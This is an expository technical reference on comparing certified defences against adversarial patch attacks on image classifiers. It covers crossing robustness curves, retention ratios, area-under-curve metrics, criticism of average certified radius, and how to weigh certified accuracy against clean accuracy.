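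A lead at a few tested sizes doesn't establish dominance, because the curves may cross at sizes the results table leaves out. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a design size of 64 pixels leads band voting with ViT-B at all three standard sizes. But band voting's certified accuracy rises by about 0.6 points for each pixel taken off the patch, which should put it ahead below about 19 pixels. Band voting also leads from 65 pixels, where PatchCleanser's certificates stop, up to band voting's own limit of 93 pixels.

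### How often curves can cross

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting robustness against attack size instead of reporting it at a single size. The paper studied attacks that can change the whole input and measured their size with a norm, a formula that combines the changes to individual values into one number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, for example, is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The paper's curve shows the share of data on which some attack of at most a given size causes an error, so it rises as attack size increases, while a certified-accuracy curve falls.

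Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that such curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of attack sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first has the lower error at every size on one list and the second has the lower error at every size on the other.

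The proof places the data on a number line, where one classifier changes its label at $-d$ and the other at $d$. Examples just to the left of $-d$ are close to the first boundary and far from the second, and the reverse is true of examples just to the right of $d$. The distances can therefore be chosen so that, as the attack grows, the two classifiers alternately fail on successive groups of examples. The first group has weight 1 and every later group has weight 2, so the more accurate classifier changes after each group.

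The theorem concerns norm-bounded changes, but a similar construction works for patches. One classifier answers "yes" if at least $T$ pixels have their red channel switched on, and another does the same for blue. A patch of side $p$ can switch off at most $p^2$ of these pixels. If "yes" is the right answer and the image has $T+q^2$ red pixels in a large solid block, the first classifier withstands every patch up to side $q$ and fails at $q+1$. The number of blue pixels separately sets the second classifier's limit. Each image can have any pair of limits, so the two curves can cross almost every time the patch's side grows by one pixel.

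The curves of real defences are more constrained than this. Those of band voting and a fixed PatchCleanser cross twice, which is about as often as their shapes allow.

Changing the axis from side to area only relabels the same patches, so it can't add or remove a crossing, but changing the patch's shape can. The closest parallel to a change of shape is a change of norm, and Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under the $\ell_2$ norm but not under $\ell_\infty$. With patches, switching from squares to thin horizontal strips would hurt band voting far more than BagCert.

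Robustness curves often cross, at least for norm-bounded attacks. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10. When attacks could change each colour value by at most 1/255, adversarial training (training on attacked images) was the best, with 62% of images still classified correctly. At 4/255 it was third with 32%, and at 8/255 it was last with 8%. Training with a provable bound on the loss rose from third place at 1/255 to first at 8/255, with 57%, 43% and 27% at the three attack sizes.

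Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found the same instability in newer models. When they varied the attack size, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking.

Risse and colleagues noticed that the curves of two models bent at about the attack size used in training, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to that size. A patch curve that stays high until the size used in training and then drops may be a sign of the same problem, unless the proof already explains the drop.

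### Two meanings of "falls more slowly"

The table compares five defences on ImageNet, using figures collected by Xiang and colleagues. Points lost is certified accuracy at 1% patches minus certified accuracy at 3% patches. The retention ratio is the 3% score divided by the 1% score.

| Defence | Clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 3% | Points lost | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT | 83.8% | 66.4% | 59.0% | 7.4 | 89% |
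| PatchGuard | 54.1% | 32.3% | 19.7% | 12.6 | 61% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.0% | 9.8 | 65% |
| Derandomized smoothing (band voting) | 44.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% | 6.5 | 63% |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 10.3 | 23% |

(Clean accuracy is for the version tested against 3% patches. The comparison is an old one, but Lyu and colleagues were still treating PatchCleanser as the state of the art in November 2025.)

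As the patch grows, derandomized smoothing loses the fewest percentage points of certified accuracy, while PatchCleanser keeps the largest share of its starting accuracy. Derandomized smoothing has only 17.7 points to lose, and a defence that started at 6% could not lose 6.5 points, so a low starting accuracy limits how many points a defence can lose.

PatchGuard certifies more images than BagCert, derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet at both sizes, yet it loses more points than any of them and has a lower retention ratio than BagCert and derandomized smoothing. Ranking by points lost or retention ratio can therefore place a defence below one that it beats at every tested size, which cannot happen with a weighted average of the scores.

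An extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "hamster". No patch can change its output, so its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1% at every patch size, which is the share of images that show hamsters. As the patch grows, it loses no percentage points and retains 100% of its certified accuracy.

Both measures are still useful. Points lost gives the number of images in every hundred that lose their certificate as the patch grows. On a fixed-defence curve, the retention ratio is the chance that an image certified at the smaller size is also certified at the larger one. Ranking defences by either measure can mislead if the starting score is not given. A plot that sets every curve to 1 at the first size, like the one for HiCert by Zhou and colleagues, omits the starting scores.

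A claim that one curve falls more gently is safe if it holds on both measures. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* describes CostCert's drop as gentler than those of its competitors. For top-5 guarantees at the standard sizes, CostCert loses about half as many points as the pairwise method and retains 92%, compared with 81% for the pairwise method. CostCert also starts higher, so the choice of measure does not affect this comparison.

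The conditions in the five-defence table aren't equal, because only PatchCleanser and PatchGuard are retuned for each patch size. PatchGuard's lead over BagCert at 1% might disappear if the PatchGuard version tuned for 3% patches had to handle both sizes.

### Half the starting score, the size limit and the crossing point

Two invented defences make the other summaries easier to compare. Defence A's certified accuracy falls in a straight line from 60% for the smallest patches to zero at 60 pixels. Defence B certifies 20% of images at every size up to 80 pixels and none beyond. Both have fixed-defence curves on 224-pixel images, with the same guarantee.

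| Summary | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at 20 px | 40% | 20% | A |
| Points lost from 10 to 50 px | 40 | 0 | B |
| Retention ratio, 10 to 50 px | 20% | 100% | B |
| Size at half the starting score | 30 px | 80 px | B |
| Size limit | 60 px | 80 px | B |
| Mean largest certified side | 18 px | 16 px | A |
| Mean largest certified area | 720 px² | 1,280 px² | B |

Most of these summaries favour B, although A certifies more images at every size below 40 pixels.

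The patch size at which a curve falls to half its starting score is like a half-life. It has the same weakness as the retention ratio, since multiplying the whole curve by a tenth doesn't change this size. It also depends heavily on which score is used as the start. For band voting with ViT-B, starting from clean accuracy, the curve reaches half (34.7%) at about 38 pixels. Starting from the score at 23 pixels, it reaches half (21.9%) at about 59 pixels, if it falls in a straight line from 39 pixels to its limit.

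The size limit marks where a guarantee becomes impossible, so it can rule out a defence but can't show that one is good. The hamster program, for example, has a size limit of 224 pixels, the whole image.

Curves A and B cross at 40 pixels. The crossing point is often the most useful number for a pair of curves, because users can compare it with the patch size they expect. It does not show how large the lead is on either side, and the curves may cross more than once. It is also hard to locate when the curves meet at a shallow angle. For example, MRCert leads VOT-CrossCert by 6.9 points at 16 pixels and trails by 1.7 at 32, so linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 29 pixels. The gap changes by only about half a point per pixel, so a sampling error of two points in the gap would move the crossing by nearly four pixels.

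### Area under the curve

Averaging over the whole curve avoids choosing one or two sizes. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends the average accuracy over all attack sizes up to a chosen maximum, because a real attacker may use a wide range of sizes.

For a fixed patch defence, the area has a simple meaning. An image $i$ whose largest certified side is $P_i$ adds 1 to the count of certified images at each of the sizes $1,2,\dots,P_i$, which makes $P_i$ in total. Therefore

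$$\sum_{p=1}^{n} C(p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P_i$$

The area under the curve equals the largest certified patch side, averaged over all the images. For the ten invented images near the start of this reference, the largest sides add up to 232 pixels, so the average is 23.2 pixels.

If the axis shows patch area, the step from side $p-1$ to side $p$ is $p^2-(p-1)^2=2p-1$ pixels wide, and the sum becomes

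$$\sum_{p=1}^{n}(2p-1)\,C(p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P_i^2$$

This is the mean largest certified area, and it gives easy images more influence than the mean side does. Of the ten images, the one with a limit of 60 pixels accounts for 26% of the mean side but 38% of the mean area.

That difference is enough to reverse a verdict. Treating the patch side as continuous, the mean sides for A and B are

$$\int_0^{60}0.6\Big(1-\frac p{60}\Big)dp=18,\qquad \int_0^{80}0.2\,dp=16$$

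and the mean areas are

$$\int_0^{60}2p\cdot0.6\Big(1-\frac p{60}\Big)dp=720,\qquad \int_0^{80}2p\cdot0.2\,dp=1280$$

With the same curves and images, A wins by two pixels on one axis and B wins by a wide margin on the other. The result also depends on where the sweep ends. If it stops at 60 pixels, the two defences tie at 720 square pixels, and if it stops any earlier, A wins on both axes.

The area under a retuned-defence curve isn't the mean of any quantity, so none of this works there. Joining PatchCleanser's published points with straight lines, and assuming a certified accuracy of about 76% at one pixel, gives an area of roughly 55 pixels for sizes up to 112. With a fixed design size $d$, PatchCleanser's mean largest side is $d\,C_d(d)$, which is 20 pixels for a design size of 32, 30 pixels for 64 and 23 pixels for 112. The area under the retuned curve is nearly twice the largest of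 these means.

Dividing each curve by its starting accuracy before taking the area does not solve the problem of the axis. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this to measure how quickly accuracy changes, which is a reasonable use. As a way to rank defences, though, it raises A's area from 18 pixels to 30 and B's from 16 to 80. B then ranks above A, and the score no longer reflects A's threefold lead in accuracy at the smallest patch sizes.

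For each image, Scionis and colleagues find the largest attack that any model in their collection withstands, and they draw a "defense frontier" from these values. Their Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the frontier. It gives a ranking without a reference size, though they note that its values depend on the models in the collection. The ranking is the same as by plain area, because every model has the same denominator.

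The index shows how much the defences' certified images overlap, which two plotted curves can't show. If B's certified images are the ones that A also handles best, the best available mean side for the pair is 24 pixels and A scores 0.75. If B certifies only images that A can't certify at all, the best available mean side is 34 pixels and A scores 0.53.

### The dispute over average certified radius

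Researchers who work on randomized smoothing have used the same kind of average for years, and it has come under strong criticism. Randomized smoothing protects against small changes spread over the whole image. It classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common label. If the true share of noisy copies with that label is $p_A>\tfrac12$, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

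$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of $R$ over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using the metric. They prove that a classifier that always gives the same label can reach any average radius if it uses enough noisy copies to estimate $p_A$, because more copies let it certify a larger radius.

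The number of copies can also change the ranking. On a balanced two-class problem with $\sigma=1$, they compared the constant classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image:

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

This matters because large budgets require a lot of compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

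Their third argument is that the average rewards progress on easy images. With $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 copies, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, which adds as much to the average as raising $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. To show that training methods can exploit this, Sun and colleagues discarded hard images, about 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set at $\sigma=0.5$, and concentrated on the easiest of the rest. The average radius rose from 0.562 with plain noise training to 0.760, the best result in their comparison. However, the curves cross, with certified accuracy falling from 68.7% to 59.3% at radius zero and rising from 4.8% to 23.0% at radius 1.75.

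They found seven papers from major conferences that claimed the best results based on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius. They suggest instead reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ and calling one model better only if it is ahead at every value from 0.5 to 1, which is dominance again. For a fixed number of copies, they also suggest plotting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This retuned curve shows what the training method can do at a known radius, not what one installed model guarantees.

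Sun and colleagues do accept that the field has made progress, since the newer methods certify more images at large radii. The average is also still in use. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats it as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) picks a noise level for each method by the area under its certified-accuracy curve. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the underlying trade-off by letting the noise level vary between images, so that one system does well at both small and large radii.

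The part of the criticism about noisy copies mostly doesn't apply to patches. The patch certificates discussed here count every vote or check every mask, so an image's largest certified side doesn't depend on how many samples are drawn.

The bias towards easy images is much weaker than for smoothing. In band voting, two extra votes of lead add one pixel to the largest certified side, whether that side was 10 pixels or 80. The area axis has some bias, because going from 80 to 81 pixels adds 161 square pixels, about eight times the 21 added by going from 10 to 11. For smoothing, the factor is more than a thousand in the extreme case. Images whose lead is too small for any certificate add nothing to the average on either axis, so a training method could still neglect them without lowering it.

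Constant classifiers are a problem for mean certified area because they can score high on it, even though the size of the image limits the score. On CIFAR-10, a program that labels everything "cat" certifies 10% of images against a patch covering all 1,024 pixels, which gives a mean certified area of 102 square pixels. Levine and Feizi's band voting has about 84% clean accuracy, certifies 57.6% of images against patches 5 pixels wide and has a size limit of 12 pixels. Even if it certified every correctly classified image up to 4 pixels and lost nothing between 5 and 12, its mean certified area would be at most about 90 square pixels, which is less than the constant classifier's.

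The constant program has a mean side of 3.2 pixels, compared with about 5 for band voting (assuming band voting's curve is a straight line from 5 pixels to the limit). With two balanced classes and 224-pixel images, however, a constant program would have a mean side of 112 pixels, higher than nearly any real defence. Mean side is therefore acceptable as a supplement to the curve on datasets with many classes, but mean area is a poor way to rank defences even on those datasets.

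### Weighting by the patch sizes expected in use

The reversal between side and area looks less mysterious once the weights are written as probabilities. Let $\pi(p)$ be the probability that a patch has side $p$. Then

$$\sum_p \pi(p)\,C(p)$$

is the expected share of patched images with a valid certificate, provided that the size of the patch doesn't depend on the image. The area under the curve is the special case in which all sizes up to some maximum are equally likely.

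Treating all patch side lengths as equally likely is different from treating all patch areas as equally likely. If every side up to 80 pixels is equally likely, A has a valid certificate for 22.5% of patched images and B for 20%. If every area up to 6,400 square pixels is equally likely, half of all patches are wider than 57 pixels, so A's figure falls to 11.3% while B's stays at 20%. Choosing an axis therefore amounts to forecasting patch sizes, and it is better to state that forecast explicitly.

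An average over sizes makes sense when something other than the attacker determines the size, such as the distance between a camera and a sign. An attacker who can choose the size will use the largest patch available. If that patch has side $L$, the worst case on a fixed-defence curve is $C(L)$, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the rest of the curve.

Often the user doesn't know $L$. It then makes sense to weight each patch size by the probability that it is the limit, rather than by how often patches of that size were seen in the past, since past attackers may have used small patches because those were enough.

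McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, modify the weighted average above by counting accuracy as zero wherever it falls below a threshold $\tau$, the minimum useful accuracy. In their example, a machine reads handwriting for postal sorting. If its mistakes cost more than it saves once the error rate exceeds 5%, it makes no difference whether accuracy is 80% or 60%. They object to the plain area because it includes performance at attack sizes where nobody would use the classifier.

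The winner then depends on the threshold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with norm-bounded attacks, the normally trained model scored best for thresholds above about 95%, and a model trained against small attacks scored best between 85% and 95%. Below 85%, the best model was one trained against larger attacks, and the size of those attacks increased as the threshold fell. For defences A and B, a 25% threshold gives B a score of zero on either axis, while a 20% threshold gives both exactly 16 pixels on the side axis.

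A threshold removes the constant classifier. McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default of 25% for ten balanced classes, well above the constant classifier's 10%. But the threshold needs to be lower for certified accuracy than for accuracy under attack, because a loose proof can leave certified accuracy far below the system's accuracy against an actual attacker. A system with 20% certified accuracy may be perfectly usable, even though little of its robustness can be proved.

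### Clean accuracy beside the curve

Most images a system receives have no patch on them, so a comparison also needs clean accuracy. The simplest way to show it is as a separate mark at the left edge of the plot, not joined to the curve. A line from that mark to the first certified point would imply that certified accuracy approaches clean accuracy as patches shrink, which is usually false for voting and masking defences. If the defence is retuned for each patch size, clean accuracy needs its own curve.

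To combine the two numbers, let $q$ be the share of images that carry a patch of side $L$. The accuracy that the defence guarantees on average is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times C(L)$$

VOT-CrossCert's certified accuracy at 32 pixels is 1.7 points higher than MRCert's, but its clean accuracy is 9.9 points lower. If certified accuracy is weighted by the fraction $q$ of images that carry a patch, and clean accuracy by $1-q$, VOT-CrossCert scores higher only when $1.7q>9.9(1-q)$, which means that more than 85% of images carry a patch.

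This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for most security problems. If a mistake on a patched image is $k$ times as bad as an ordinary one, the condition becomes $1.7qk>9.9(1-q)$. With patches on 1% of images ($q=0.01$), $k$ has to be more than about 580. The calculation counts every uncertified image as a failure under attack, so it can underrate a defence with a looser proof. It still shows that a small lead in certified accuracy is worth little when it comes with a ten-point loss of clean accuracy.

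### Choosing between A and B

Suppose A has 80% clean accuracy and B has 72%. Three users are choosing between them, and each knows the largest patch an attacker could apply.

| Largest patch | Certified by A | Certified by B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 px | 35% | 20% | A |
| 45 px | 15% | 20% | Usually A |
| 70 px | 0 | 20% | B, if attacks are costly enough |

A is the better choice for the first user. It has higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at every patch size up to 25 pixels, so it dominates B within the range that matters. B's flat curve, higher size limit and larger mean area make no difference here.

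For the second user, B guarantees five more images in every hundred against the largest patch, and A labels eight more correctly when there is no patch. If 1% of images carry a patch, B is better only when a mistake under attack does at least 160 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Uncertainty about the largest patch size strengthens the case for A. If that size is equally likely to be 25 or 45 pixels, A's expected certified accuracy is 25% and B's is still 20%.

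The third user gets no guarantee from A. With patches on 1% of images, B is worth its eight points of clean accuracy if a mistake under attack is at least 40 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A ratio that high is plausible for a car reading road signs but unlikely for an app that sorts holiday photographs. Even with B, four out of five images have no certificate, so the car's owner would do better to look for a third defence or a way to keep patches that large off the signs.
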